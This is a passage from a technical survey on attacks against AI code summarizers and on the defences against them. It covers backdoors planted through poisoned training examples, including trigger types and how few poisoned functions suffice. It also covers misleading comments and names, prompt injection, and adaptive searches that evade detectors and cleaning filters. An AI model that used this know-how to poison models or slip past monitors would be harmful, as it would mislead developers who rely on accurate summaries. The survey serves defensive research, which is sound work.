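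An attacker can also use several files to create the false corroboration that RARE-Bench measured. If the attacker adds a comment about an archive to `export_report` and a matching comment to another file, a model may treat the second as confirmation of the first. A project's version history records who wrote each line, so a summarizer could in principle use it to count both comments as one source. No study covered here has tested this on source code.

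A direct test would leave the summarized function unchanged and edit only the other files that the assistant reads. It would measure clean accuracy with the original files included, since extra context can change a summary without any attack. Its benign control would rename as many identifiers in those files as the attack does, using equally natural names and the same number of attempts.

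## Summarizers trained on poisoned examples

A backdoor attack changes some of the model's training examples, whereas the attacks covered so far change the input to a trained model.

### Planting a backdoor

To poison a training pair, the attacker adds a trigger to the function and replaces its docstring with a chosen sentence, called the target. The simplest trigger in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) is an `if` statement whose condition can never be true. The paper's target is "This function is to load train data from the disk safely."

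During training, the model adjusts its weights to make each docstring more probable given its function. The poisoned functions have little in common except the trigger, so the trigger is the best predictor of the target. The clean pairs still teach the model to summarize ordinary code. After training, the attacker can add the trigger to `export_report`, and the model will tend to describe it as a function that loads training data.

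A reviewer who can see the code would probably notice that this summary is wrong. An attacker could hide the deletion better with a target such as "Writes the report rows to a file". The main experiments use one irrelevant sentence for every function, which makes successes easy to count but doesn't test this subtler kind of backdoor.

Researchers have tried several kinds of trigger:

- A fixed trigger is the same dead code every time.
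- A grammar trigger varies within a few templates, such as an `if` or `while` statement with an impossible condition.
- An LLM-generated trigger is different text for each function.
- An adaptive trigger renames identifiers in a way that suits each function.

Anyone whose code ends up in a training set can supply poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues found that half the repositories in CodeSearchNet's Java collection contribute at least 20 functions, so a single repository could supply 20 poisoned examples.

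### What attack success rate counts here

In a backdoor attack, success means that the model produces the target. Wang and colleagues run the backdoored model $M_b$ on a set of functions $D$ and calculate

$$\text{Rate}(D)=\frac{\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{1}[M_b(x)=\tau]}{|D|}$$

where $\tau$ is the target and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the summary matches it and 0 otherwise. When every function in $D$ contains the trigger, the result is the attack success rate (ASR). When none does, it is the false trigger rate, or how often ordinary code sets off the backdoor.

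The backdoor ASR can differ widely from the standard one, which counts only correct summaries that the attack spoils, as in this invented test of two models on 1,000 functions:

| | Backdoored model | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct summaries without the trigger | 600 | 600 |
| Target sentences with the trigger | 700 | 0 |
| Correct summaries lost when the trigger is added | 450 | 60 |
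| Backdoor ASR | 700/1,000 = 70% | 0/1,000 = 0% |
| Standard ASR | 450/600 = 75% | 60/600 = 10% |

The extra code makes the unpoisoned model get 60 summaries wrong that it would otherwise get right, but the model never writes the attacker's sentence. The 700 successful attacks on the backdoored model include functions it would have summarized wrongly even without the extra code, and the standard attack success rate (ASR) excludes those functions.

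Ordinary variation hardly affects the backdoor ASR, because a model is very unlikely to write the attacker's exact sentence by chance. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) searched for inputs that act like triggers in models nobody had deliberately poisoned. Their ASR was 5.80% for summarization, compared with an average of 68.06% for one model on defect detection.

The backdoor ASR does not measure the quality of the model's other summaries. A broken model that answers every request with the target has an ASR of 100%, so a study also needs to report the false trigger rate and a quality score on clean code.

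That score has to be measured on clean code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) trained CodeBERT on data with a fixed trigger in 10% of the examples. On clean test code, the model's BLEU score was 17.55, almost the same as the unpoisoned model's 17.69. When 10% of the test data was also poisoned, it scored 26.08. The model probably reproduced the attacker's sentence exactly in the poisoned cases and scored 100 on each, which would give an average of about 25.8. A developer who tested on data from the same poisoned source might therefore prefer the backdoored model.

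### How few poisoned examples are enough

Wang and colleagues trained three small models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, to summarize Java functions. When trained on clean data, the models had BLEU-4 scores of 19.3, 19.2 and 18.3, respectively.

With 10,000 training examples, one poisoned function had no effect. As the number of poisoned functions increased from three to nine, the ASR rose from zero to over 80% for every combination of model and trigger except PLBART with LLM-generated triggers. With 50 or more, every ASR was above 95%. The false trigger rate stayed below 0.2% for CodeT5 and CodeT5+ when less than 1% of the data was poisoned.

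The team then put 20 poisoned functions into much larger training sets, including the full collection of 454,451:

| Model and trigger | ASR, 300,000 examples | ASR, 454,451 examples |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, fixed | 82.9% | 2.16% |
| CodeT5, grammar | 51.8% | 14.1% |
| CodeT5, LLM-generated | under 2% | 0% |
| CodeT5+, fixed | 61.1% | 2.94% |
| CodeT5+, grammar | 10.3% | 0.16% |
| CodeT5+, LLM-generated | 49.4% | 0.02% |

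Poisoning 20 of 454,451 training examples was enough to plant a weak backdoor. The best trigger worked on about one function in seven, and the others worked on fewer than 3%. PLBART never produced the target summary with 20 poisoned functions, even with smaller training sets of 100,000 to 300,000.

These results support the team's argument that the poisoning rate alone is a poor measure of the threat. One poisoned function in 10,000 had no effect, while 20 in 200,000, the same rate, worked with all three kinds of trigger on CodeT5 and CodeT5+. The number of poisoned examples isn't enough either, since the fixed trigger almost stopped working on CodeT5 when the training set grew by half. Some of the variation may also come from differences between training runs. The grammar trigger's ASR on CodeT5 rose from 10% with 250,000 examples to 51.8% with 300,000, although more clean data should have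 weakened it.

Even a weak backdoor can be useful to an attacker who can test the trigger on the finished model before submitting the code.

### What strengthens or weakens a backdoor

Fixed triggers generally had the highest attack success rate and LLM-generated ones the lowest, presumably because a model learns an unchanging pattern more easily. LLM-generated triggers also set off the backdoor by accident more often.

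Wang and colleagues tested 96 words as triggers by placing each one in a print statement that never runs. Rarer words tended to have higher ASRs, but the correlations between word frequency and ASR were only −0.22 for CodeT5, −0.11 for CodeT5+ and −0.40 for PLBART, so rarity accounted for at most 16% of the variation. They also tried six symbols that were absent from the training data, such as Greek letters and emoji. These had above-average ASRs in 17 of 18 tests and almost never caused false triggers.

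Longer triggers made the attack more successful. With five poisoned functions among 10,000, CodeT5+ had an average ASR of 2.4% when the trigger contained one to five extra tokens and 29.6% when it contained six to ten.

ASR depended heavily on batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each weight update. With ten poisoned functions among 10,000, the average ASR fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at 32. In a large batch, clean examples dilute the influence of a poisoned one. The model also makes fewer updates in total, so it may learn less of everything. PLBART's BLEU-4 score fell to 2.7 at a batch size of 32, which means it had barely learned to summarize. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ stayed above 17, so the larger batch gave them some protection with a modest loss of summary quality.

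More training can also weaken a backdoor. With five poisoned functions in the training data, CodeT5+'s ASR for the fixed trigger fell from over 90% after four passes to about 25% after ten. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model began to memorize the five functions instead of the trigger they shared.

Raising the temperature when the model writes a summary helped only against weak backdoors. With five poisoned functions, going from 0 to 1.2 nearly halved CodeT5's ASR for fixed and grammar triggers. With 50 or 500, every ASR stayed above 94%. This is because an attack counts as successful only if the model chooses every token of the target sentence correctly, and the sentence has about a dozen. If the model chooses each token with a probability of 90%, it writes the whole sentence 28% of the time, compared with 99% of the time at a probability of 99.9%. A sentence with one word changed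 counts as a failed attack, even though it could mislead a reader just as much.

### Why the detector missed every poisoned function

A developer who suspects poisoning can try to find and remove the poisoned examples before training the final model. The usual method is spectral signatures, which *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced for image models, where it often removed every poisoned example. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) adapted it to programs. It has four steps:

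1. Train a model on the suspect data and use it to turn each function into a vector $r_i$.
2. Find the direction $v$ in which the vectors vary most.
3. Score each function by its distance from the average $\bar r$ in that direction, $\left((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\right)^2$.
4. Remove the functions with the highest scores and train again.

The method works if the poisoned functions are numerous and distinctive enough to determine $v$. Wang and colleagues tried it on two datasets, one with 8 poisoned functions among 10,000 and the other with 20 among 300,000. They removed 1.5 times as many functions as they had poisoned (12 and 30), but none of those removed was poisoned.

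A rough calculation suggests why. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the functions is poisoned and their vectors lie a distance $d$ from the clean ones, they add about $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ to the variance in that direction. To match the variation among clean functions, whose standard deviation in their widest direction is $\sigma$, they need

$$d \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}$$

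At a poisoning rate of 5%, that is 4.6 standard deviations. For 20 poisoned functions among 300,000, it is about 122. The direction of greatest variation will therefore almost certainly reflect ordinary differences between functions, such as their length, and unusual but harmless code will get the highest scores.

Checking more directions can make cleaning more effective. When Le, Le-Cong and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data, the ASR after cleaning averaged 97.8% with one to three directions and 10.8% with ten or more. But 1% is 150 times the poisoning rate in the 300,000-function test, so checking more directions might not have found the 20 poisoned functions in that test.

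At higher poisoning rates, the result depended heavily on the settings. The team compared the usual ones with the best of 28 combinations:

| Trigger and poisoning rate | ASR after cleaning, usual settings | ASR after cleaning, best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed, 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammar, 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Grammar, 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive, 5% | 0% | 0% |
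| Adaptive, 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

The researchers found the best settings by measuring the ASR after each attempt. A real defender can't do that because they don't know the trigger, so the last column shows what the method could achieve if the defender found the best settings by luck or guesswork. The 28 combinations removed 10% or 15% of the training data, most of it harmless, but this changed BLEU scores by about a point or less.

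The share of poisoned examples that a detector removes can also be a misleading measure of a defence. Its correlation with the defence's success was only 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. In a small test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, the fixed trigger still had an ASR of 100% even though fewer than one in 1,000 of the remaining examples were poisoned.

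Other detectors have similar trouble. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which activation clustering, which groups examples by the model's internal activity, caught less than 1.24% of the poisoned examples at a 0.5% poisoning rate. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024), which studies code completion, using spectral signatures to discard 2% of the data removed over half the poison for most attacks. But for one attack, the defender had to discard 60% of the data to remove 80% of the poison.

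### What carries over to larger models

Wang and colleagues' results apply most directly to an organization that trains its own small summarizer on public code. A current general-purpose model learns from far more data, goes through several kinds of training and answers requests in many forms. Nobody appears to have measured how many poisoned functions it would take to make such a model produce a summary chosen by the attacker.

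Using a larger model or more training data may alone offer little protection against poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. With 250 poisoned documents, every model learned to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

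They also checked that phrases resembling the trigger did not set off the backdoor. A similar test for code would use dead code that differs slightly from the trigger.

Further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The team did not test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Omitting one deletion from an otherwise accurate summary might take more examples to teach than writing gibberish, which is a much simpler behaviour.

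Some behaviours need far more poison. *Kerkoporta* (2026) tried to teach coding agents to leak a configuration file when they encountered a trigger. With up to 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack sometimes worked in familiar situations but never in ones unlike the training examples. Higher poisoning rates succeeded, but at 50%, the attack almost never worked in unfamiliar situations if the poisoned examples left out the reasoning about the trigger and the leak. For the same reason, a general-purpose model asked to summarize unfamiliar code might need more varied poison than CodeT5 did.

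An attacker can also poison a pre-trained model before other developers fine-tune it for their own tasks. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* reports that such a backdoor survived fine-tuning on clean data, with an average ASR of up to 91.62% and a performance loss of 1.26%. Developers can't stop this attack by searching their fine-tuning data for poisoned examples, because that data contains none.

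## Defences that warn the model or clean the code first

People who run a summarizer usually can't retrain the model behind it, but they can change what it reads. They can add a warning or some examples to the prompt, or edit the code first by removing comments, replacing names or deleting code that never runs. These changes also affect summaries of unattacked code, so judging a defence requires both the remaining attack success rate and the share of answers on unattacked code that the defence preserves.

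### Prompts that describe the attack

Zhang and colleagues tested prompt defences in their transfer experiment, so the results are from 2023 and 2024 and from models of that time. They assumed the defender knows what kinds of edits the attacker makes and has some attacked programs with their correct names.

In one defence, the team doubled the number of solved examples in the prompt by adding attacked functions with their correct names.

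Another defence tells the model to undo the attack. The hand-written prompt told it to remove false `if` statements and print statements before choosing a name. At first the team made two requests, one to clean the code and one to name the result. In their printed example, GPT-4 removed every inserted line but GPT-3.5 left one in. In other cases the cleaning worked but the name was still wrong. They then combined the steps into one request, which is cheaper. However, the model no longer writes out the cleaned code, so nobody can check what it removed. Asking it to standardize variable names as well made the prompt less effective.

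The team also had GPT-4 write two versions of the instruction. For the first, GPT-4 saw pairs of original and attacked programs. For the second, it also received a list of the possible edits, and the instruction it wrote covered all of them, including restoring the original names. Both instructions told the model to preserve the program's logic.

The table shows how each defence performed. "Clean answers kept" is the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct on unmodified code. The last column is calculated from the published figures and explained below.

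| Model (undefended ASR) | Defence | Clean answers kept | ASR | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (21.04%) | Attacked examples | 91.94% | 14.63% | 56% |
| | Hand-written instruction | 91.79% | 16.57% | 65% |
| | LLM-written, from examples | 95.4% | 4.3% | 22% |
| | LLM-written, from list of edits | 94.96% | 3.86% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 (29.49%) | Attacked examples | 93.57% | 30.15% | never |
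| | Hand-written instruction | 92.59% | 24.71% | 61% |
| | LLM-written, from examples | 89.71% | 10.48% | 35% |
| | LLM-written, from list of edits | 94.3% | 6.07% | 20% |
| Claude 2 (22.99%) | Attacked examples | 86.58% | 10.91% | 53% |
| | Hand-written instruction | 82.38% | 20.97% | 90% |
| Claude Instant 1 (25.11%) | Attacked examples | 90.51% | 9.70% | 38% |
| | Hand-written instruction | 79.75% | 19.20% | 77% |

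CodeLlama, which could barely do the task, got worse with both defences the team tried on it.

With the instruction written from examples, the attack had an ASR of 4.3% on GPT-4, or about 29 of 670 programs, according to the 2023 paper's table, although the paper's text says the attack had no effect. That claim is close to true in a weaker sense, because GPT-4 with that prompt also misnamed 4.6% of the unmodified programs, so most of the remaining failures may come from the new prompt rather than the attack.

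### How common attacks must be before a defence pays

A defence that runs on every program loses some clean answers and saves some attacked ones. Let $q$ be the share of programs that are attacked, $k$ the share of clean answers kept, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ the ASR without and with the defence. The defence reduces the total number of errors if

$$q\,(A_0-A_1) > (1-q)(1-k)$$

The two sides are equal when

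$$q = \frac{1-k}{(1-k)+(A_0-A_1)}$$

GPT-4's best defence loses about 34 of 670 answers on clean code. If every program is attacked, it cuts failures from 141 to about 26, a reduction of about 115. The defence therefore prevents more failures than it causes only if more than about 23% of the programs are attacked (34/(34+115)).

Few summarizers are likely to face attacks that often. If one program in 100 is attacked, GPT-4 makes about 21 errors without the defence and about 503 with it, out of 10,000 programs it would normally get right.

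This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. A summary that hides the deletion in `export_report` could do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. If an error caused by an attack does ten times as much harm, the break-even point falls to about 3%.

The calculation also excludes any gains among the 330 programs GPT-4 misnamed with the original prompt. GPT-4 named the other 670 correctly, so a new prompt can only lose answers among them. Much of the loss of 34 may also be the normal result of changing a prompt, as with the "I don't know" option, in which case the true break-even point is lower.

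### The same prompts against a different attack

The break-even figures hold only for the edits computed on the small network. Zhang and colleagues also tried the defences against their other attack, in which an LLM writes misleading print statements. These are the ASRs for GPT-4:

| Attack | No defence | Attacked examples | Hand-written instruction | LLM-written, from examples | LLM-written, from list |
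|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits from the small network | 21.04% | 14.63% | 16.57% | 4.3% | 3.86% |
| One LLM-written insertion | 18.66% | 14.93% | 11.79% | 12.84% | 12.99% |
| Five LLM-written insertions | 21.94% | 8.81% | 12.69% | 17.91% | 22.24% |
| Highest of the three | 21.94% | 14.93% | 16.57% | 17.91% | 22.24% |

The defence that worked best against the first attack did not lower the ASR against five insertions. The ASR was 22.24% with the defence and 21.94% with none, even though the defence included an instruction to remove added print statements. The small network's edits are easy to recognize as additions because they often contain words unrelated to the program, while a readable message written to suit the function looks like something its programmer might have included.

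The last row shows what an attacker could achieve by choosing the best of the three attacks against each defence. The ranking almost reverses: attacked examples become the best defence and the instruction from the list becomes the worst. On GPT-3.5, the largest reduction any defence achieved in the ASR for five insertions was from 50.91% to 38.88%.

### Telling the model to distrust comments

A general warning can be written without knowing how the attacker edited the code. One such warning gave no protection against altered versions of familiar routines, but a warning about comments at least identifies which text may be unreliable.

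Thornton tested a prompt that told models to treat all comments as untrusted and to judge only the executable code. In the commercial models, this warning cut the new misses caused by his hostile comments from 14 to 4. Another prompt, which made the models trace data through the program in fixed steps, allowed 10. These counts are small, and the comments were fixed in advance.

The warning did much less against comments that an attacker could revise. Wu and Nita-Rotaru compared several defences on their four bug detectors. OpenVul and VulnLLM-R are small models trained for security work, Vul-RAG looks up similar past flaws, and VulTrial has several LLM agents debate the verdict. The attacker could revise its comments against every defence in this table:

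| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Warning that comments are untrusted | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Warning, with a verdict on the code first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100% |
| Code-only verdict from a separate request | 49.6% | 0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |

The detectors often cited the warning and later repeated the comment's claim as fact. Requesting the initial verdict separately, on code without comments, worked much better for OpenVul and VulnLLM-R because the comment could not influence that verdict. It hardly helped VulTrial, where later agents could argue that the first verdict was wrong. These figures are all ASRs, so they do not show how many real bugs each defence makes a detector miss when the comments are honest.

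False claims can also reach a model from outside the file. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) forged the author details of a code change and a report from an earlier security scan. In a simulated review system, this made a model miss up to 97% of the flaws it had previously detected. Telling the model to ignore everything except the code did not stop the attack.

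### Removing comments

Deleting comments before the model reads the code defeats any attack that exists only in comments. It does not stop attacks in names, strings, commit messages or other files. It also removes legitimate explanations that a summarizer cannot recover from the remaining code, such as why `export_report` keeps 30 days of rows.

Thornton concludes that removing comments harms weaker models, but his figures do not establish this. They show the share of flaws each model found:

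| Model | With hostile comments | After removing comments | Version written without comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 96.9% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.9% | 95.9% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 93.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 92.0% | 91.0% | 96.1% |

The last two columns differ by up to five points, although they should match because removing every comment should restore the comment-free program. Ordinary variation could explain some of this difference. The defence tests also seem to have included the elaborate comments, which Thornton had added only to 30 mostly easier programs. The gaps between the first two columns are no larger, so they are weak evidence that removal helps or harms. DeepSeek's four-point fall only cancels a statistically insignificant improvement with hostile comments.

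Thornton's other defences keep the comments. Running each model with and without them and combining the findings gave a detection rate of 96.1%, compared with 93.2% for removal alone. Combining findings cannot lower the detection rate, though, and he did not measure false alarms. Adding results from static analysis tools, which check code for known kinds of flaw without running it, gave 96.9%. The benchmark favoured this method because he had confirmed that such tools could detect every flaw in it.

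Running the model twice, with and without comments, could work well for summaries. If a summary of `export_report` mentions an archive only when the comments are present, that claim comes from a comment, and the summarizer could flag it for the reader. No study covered here has measured this.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru tried a more selective filter, in which a separate LLM removed any comment that the visible code couldn't confirm. Only 0.4% to 2.8% of the attacker's strongest comments got through. But the attacker had written those comments to fool the detectors and had no chance to revise them against the filter. The filter would also remove a true comment about an archive elsewhere in the system, because the function contains no evidence of it.

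### Standardizing names

Replacing every name with a placeholder removes misleading names along with accurate ones. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020) applies a similar idea to programming style. An attacker disguises a program's author by changing a loop, an output command and a Boolean value. The defence applies rewrite rules to such features until no rule applies, so the original and all the disguised versions become the same text.

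If $N$ is the cleaning step, $P$ the original program and $P'$ the attacked one, the defence is complete whenever

$$N(P) = N(P')$$

The model then receives the same input with or without the attack, so the summaries can differ only through random variation. The defence's only drawback is therefore lower accuracy on unattacked code.

Real tools stop short of this. *Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of whether LLMs can tell which model wrote a program, uses a cleaner that removes comments and type labels and renames local variables, parameters and nested functions. It would turn `export_report` into this:

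```python
def export_report(v0, v1):
    v2 = v0.execute("SELECT id, created, total FROM report").fetchall()
    with open(v1, 'w', newline='') as v3:
        csv.writer(v3).writerows(v2)
    v0.execute("DELETE FROM report WHERE created < date('now', '-30 days')")
    v0.commit()
```

The cleaner leaves strings unchanged, and it also keeps the function's own name because other code calls it. If an attacker had named the function `backup_report`, the most influential false name would remain. A summarizer does not have to run its copy of the code, so its cleaner could replace that name too. Even simple renaming is easy to get wrong. Early versions of the cleaner missed some names and broke some import statements, so the researchers had to repeat the affected tests.

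Whether standardizing names is worthwhile depends on how much the model relies on them. Shen and colleagues' *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that misleading names did more damage than placeholders on all four of its main tasks. In its test with two descriptions, standardizing would have protected GPT-4o mini without hurting its performance. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 11.4 points with placeholders and another 29 with false names, so by the same break-even formula, standardizing would help that model only if at least 28% of programs had false names.

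Standardizing code probably harms written summaries more. Doing it to every program might lower scores on code that hasn't been tampered with by an amount similar to the 11 to 29 points that Le and colleagues measured for whole classes. That loss might be acceptable for a security check that only has to detect whether the code deletes anything.

### Deleting dead code and suspicious text

A tool can safely delete a branch whose condition is plainly false, along with strings that no statement uses. This would stop the simplest dead-code attacks, but it would not remove misleading print statements, because they run. No tool can decide in every case whether a piece of code will run.

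An LLM that cleans the code could even complete the attack. Suppose `export_report` deletes old rows only if the altered vowel check returns false, which it always does. A cleaner that misreads the check will remove the row deletion as dead code, and the summarizer will then accurately describe a program that no longer deletes rows. Removing dead code can also discard information a maintainer wants, such as a temporarily disabled feature.

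Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, present a cleaner that removes or replaces only suspicious comments, strings, names and code blocks. It works on the copy the model reads and leaves the real program alone. Each item goes through up to three checks:

1. The cleaner looks for known injection phrases, hidden characters, and conspicuous code with little connection to the rest of the program.
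2. A small local model measures how improbable the item's words are, which can expose text produced by an automated search.
3. The cleaner replaces the item with something neutral and measures how much the local model's answer changes. A large change suggests that the item is steering the model.

The third check is for natural-looking names, which the others tend to miss. On three commercial models, cleaning reduced but did not eliminate successful attacks:

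| Model | ASR before cleaning | ASR after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.11% | 7.72% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 18.32% | 5.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.14% | 8.28% |

On harmless code, the share of programming problems solved fell by 6.23 percentage points, and exact matches on a test using repository code fell from 100% to 67.33%. These losses and the benefits come from different tasks, so the results don't show when the benefits outweigh the losses.

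The third check would also need changes before it could protect a summarizer, because it compares the model's probabilities at a single point, such as the first word of a yes-or-no verdict. A summary of `export_report` can begin with "Writes the report rows" whether or not it later mentions the deletion.

### Marking code as data

A summarizer can also leave the code intact, including all comments and names, and put markers around it with an instruction to treat everything inside as data. This defence targets injected instructions, so a model can follow it fully and still base its summary on a false comment about an archive.

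The protection is weak even against instructions. In RARE-Bench, models still proposed the attacker's action in 15 of 40 cases after similar marking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two defences on AI agents that use tools. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but when an automated search could revise its attacks against each defence, the ASR exceeded 95% for both.

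### Attackers who know the defence

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported ASRs near zero. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One method was an automated search that proposes text, scores the response, keeps the most promising versions and tries again. More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break the defences. On a subset of the tests, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

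Four of the 12 defences were separate detectors that screen text before the model acts on it. The search evaded three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. It had access to each detector's confidence score, which an outside attacker might not have. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary workplace notes, so a stricter detector would also have blocked harmless notes.

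The same thing happened with decompiled programs. Crawford and McClure built a filter that searches for the fake conversation markers in their attacks. A small change to the markers' format got all 20 attacks past the filter, but it also broke many of them, leaving eight that worked on Qwen3-8B and ten on GPT-OSS-120B.

They then trained a small neural network to detect planted text. Given lists of each program's strings, it caught all 20 attacks in both formats. On a separate test set it missed no attacks, but about one in six of its alarms was false. When the attack's search was also designed to evade this detector, the search found a working, undetected attack for each of the 20 programs. The detector was harder to evade when it checked the decompiled functions instead, but the search still succeeded for 13 of the 20.

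A capable LLM used as the cleaner can itself be attacked. *CommandSans* (2025) shows an email that first tells the cleaner to skip certain passages and then puts the real instruction inside them. When GPT-4 was the cleaner, it returned the email unchanged. An attacker could try the same approach on Wu and Nita-Rotaru's comment filter, so the filter's low figures probably overstate its protection.

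A defence can therefore look nearly perfect until someone tests it with attacks revised to beat it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tries standard attacks first, then reworded ones, and finally ten rounds of revision against the specific defence. Attacks on its text cleaner had a noticeable ASR only in the final stage. No one has tested the prompt defences by Zhang and colleagues this way, but their LLM-written insertions defeated the best one even though they weren't designed to beat the defences.

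*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from a model under nine sets of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That check works because the defender knows what the secret looks like. A summary that omits the deletion in `export_report` contains nothing to search for, so a similar check would need a source other than the summarizer to establish that the function deletes rows.

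## Training for robustness and checking summaries against behaviour

Developers can retrain a summarizer to describe a program the same way before and after an attacker's edits. People who can't retrain it can still check its summaries against what the program does.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked programs to the training data, each paired with its correct summary. Suppose the data contains `export_report` twice, once with its original names and once with false ones, and both copies have the same docstring. Only the names differ, so the model does better if it relies on the statements.

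Ideally, the developer would solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{P'\in E(P)}\ell(M_\theta(P'),y)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ is the correct summary, $\ell$ is the loss, and $E(P)$ is the set of edited versions of program $P$ that the attacker could produce. The inner part finds the most damaging edit, and the outer part trains the model to withstand it. The most damaging edit changes as the model learns, so the developer has to keep attacking every program throughout training, which is expensive.

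This training protects best against edits the model has seen because, in practice, $E(P)$ contains only the edits the developer thought to include. For example, training on renamed programs teaches a model to rely less on names but doesn't target its reliance on comments.

Zhou and colleagues, who created the renaming attack ACCENT in 2021, tried a cheaper method called masked training. It replaces a few randomly chosen names in each program with a blank token and minimizes the loss on both copies:

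$$\lambda\,\ell(M_\theta(P),y)+(1-\lambda)\,\ell(M_\theta(P_{\text{masked}}),y)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much the original copy counts. The table compares this method with ordinary training and with adding ACCENT's attacked programs to the training data. Each cell gives the BLEU score on original Java functions, then on functions in which ACCENT changed up to two names.

| Model | Ordinary training | Attacked programs added | Masked training |
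|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 35.47 / 13.08 | 38.14 / 22.62 | 39.60 / 31.88 |
| Transformer | 44.58 / 13.23 | 34.14 / 18.10 | 44.84 / 40.10 |
| Graph network | 39.41 / 16.44 | 34.28 / 17.32 | 36.55 / 19.56 |
| CSCG | 42.39 / 8.85 | 35.37 / 15.93 | 35.39 / 18.37 |
| Rencos | 44.00 / 40.68 | 41.47 / 40.33 | 43.73 / 43.51 |

Masked training almost eliminated the damage from attacks on the Transformer without lowering its score on original code. It helped CSCG much less: that model lost seven points on original code and still scored only 18.37 under attack. Across Java and Python, masked training lowered the score on original code in seven of ten cases, and adding attacked programs to the training data lowered it in eight.

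Zhou and colleagues don't state whether they ran ACCENT's search again on each retrained model. If they reused the old edits, the scores show resistance to a transfer attack but not to an attacker who adapts to the new model.

*Vulnerable Code Search* reports a similar test on a model that finds code matching a description. Fine-tuning only on attacked programs made the model highly resistant to edits made in advance for its earlier version or for another model. Mixing in ordinary search data gave a better balance between good search results and some added resistance.

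### Training on code that gets harder to read

In *Readability-Robust Code Summarization via Meta Curriculum Learning*, Zeng, Chai and colleagues (2026) claim that a model can become more robust without losing any quality on ordinary code. Their method, RoFTCodeSum, uses three versions of each function. The first is the original, the second has a meaningless function name such as `func_1`, and the third also has placeholders for its parameter and variable names. A separate set adds dead code instead of changing names, first five lines and then ten.

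Each training step has three parts:

1. The model updates its weights on a batch of original functions.
2. For each harder version, a temporary copy of the model trains on half a batch and is then scored on the other half.
3. The real model updates its weights to improve the copies' scores.

The last part favours weights from which the model can quickly learn to read the harder code. These are the BLEU-4 scores for DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

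| Fine-tuning method | Original code | Function name replaced | All local names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code only | 23.87 | 20.93 | 15.78 |
| All three versions mixed together | 24.39 | 22.28 | 21.22 |
| RoFTCodeSum | 24.94 | 23.18 | 22.39 |

When all local names were replaced, RoFTCodeSum scored 6.6 points higher than fine-tuning on the original code. Training on a simple mix of the three versions gained 5.4 of those points, so most of the benefit came from the altered examples, not from the more elaborate training steps.

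Dead code did less damage, even to the model fine-tuned on original code. Ten inserted lines lowered that model's score from 23.87 to 23.08 and RoFTCodeSum's from 24.91 to 24.65. In one example, the inserted lines included a variable called `glassless`, and the first model changed its summary from "Add a new filter to the filter list" to "Filter a new glass", while RoFTCodeSum's summary stayed the same.

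These results fit the claim about quality. RoFTCodeSum raised the score on original code by 1.07 points for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.85 for the similarly small Qwen2.5-Coder. But mixing the three versions also raised the score by about half a point on each model. Both methods gave the model more examples to learn from, and Zeng and colleagues report no comparison with equally long training on original code, so some of the improvement may come from more training.

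In the same renaming experiment, two rival methods lowered the scores on original code by 0.02 to 0.41 points. The losses in Zhou and colleagues' experiments were often far larger. A developer can therefore sometimes gain robustness without losing quality on ordinary code, but can't count on it.

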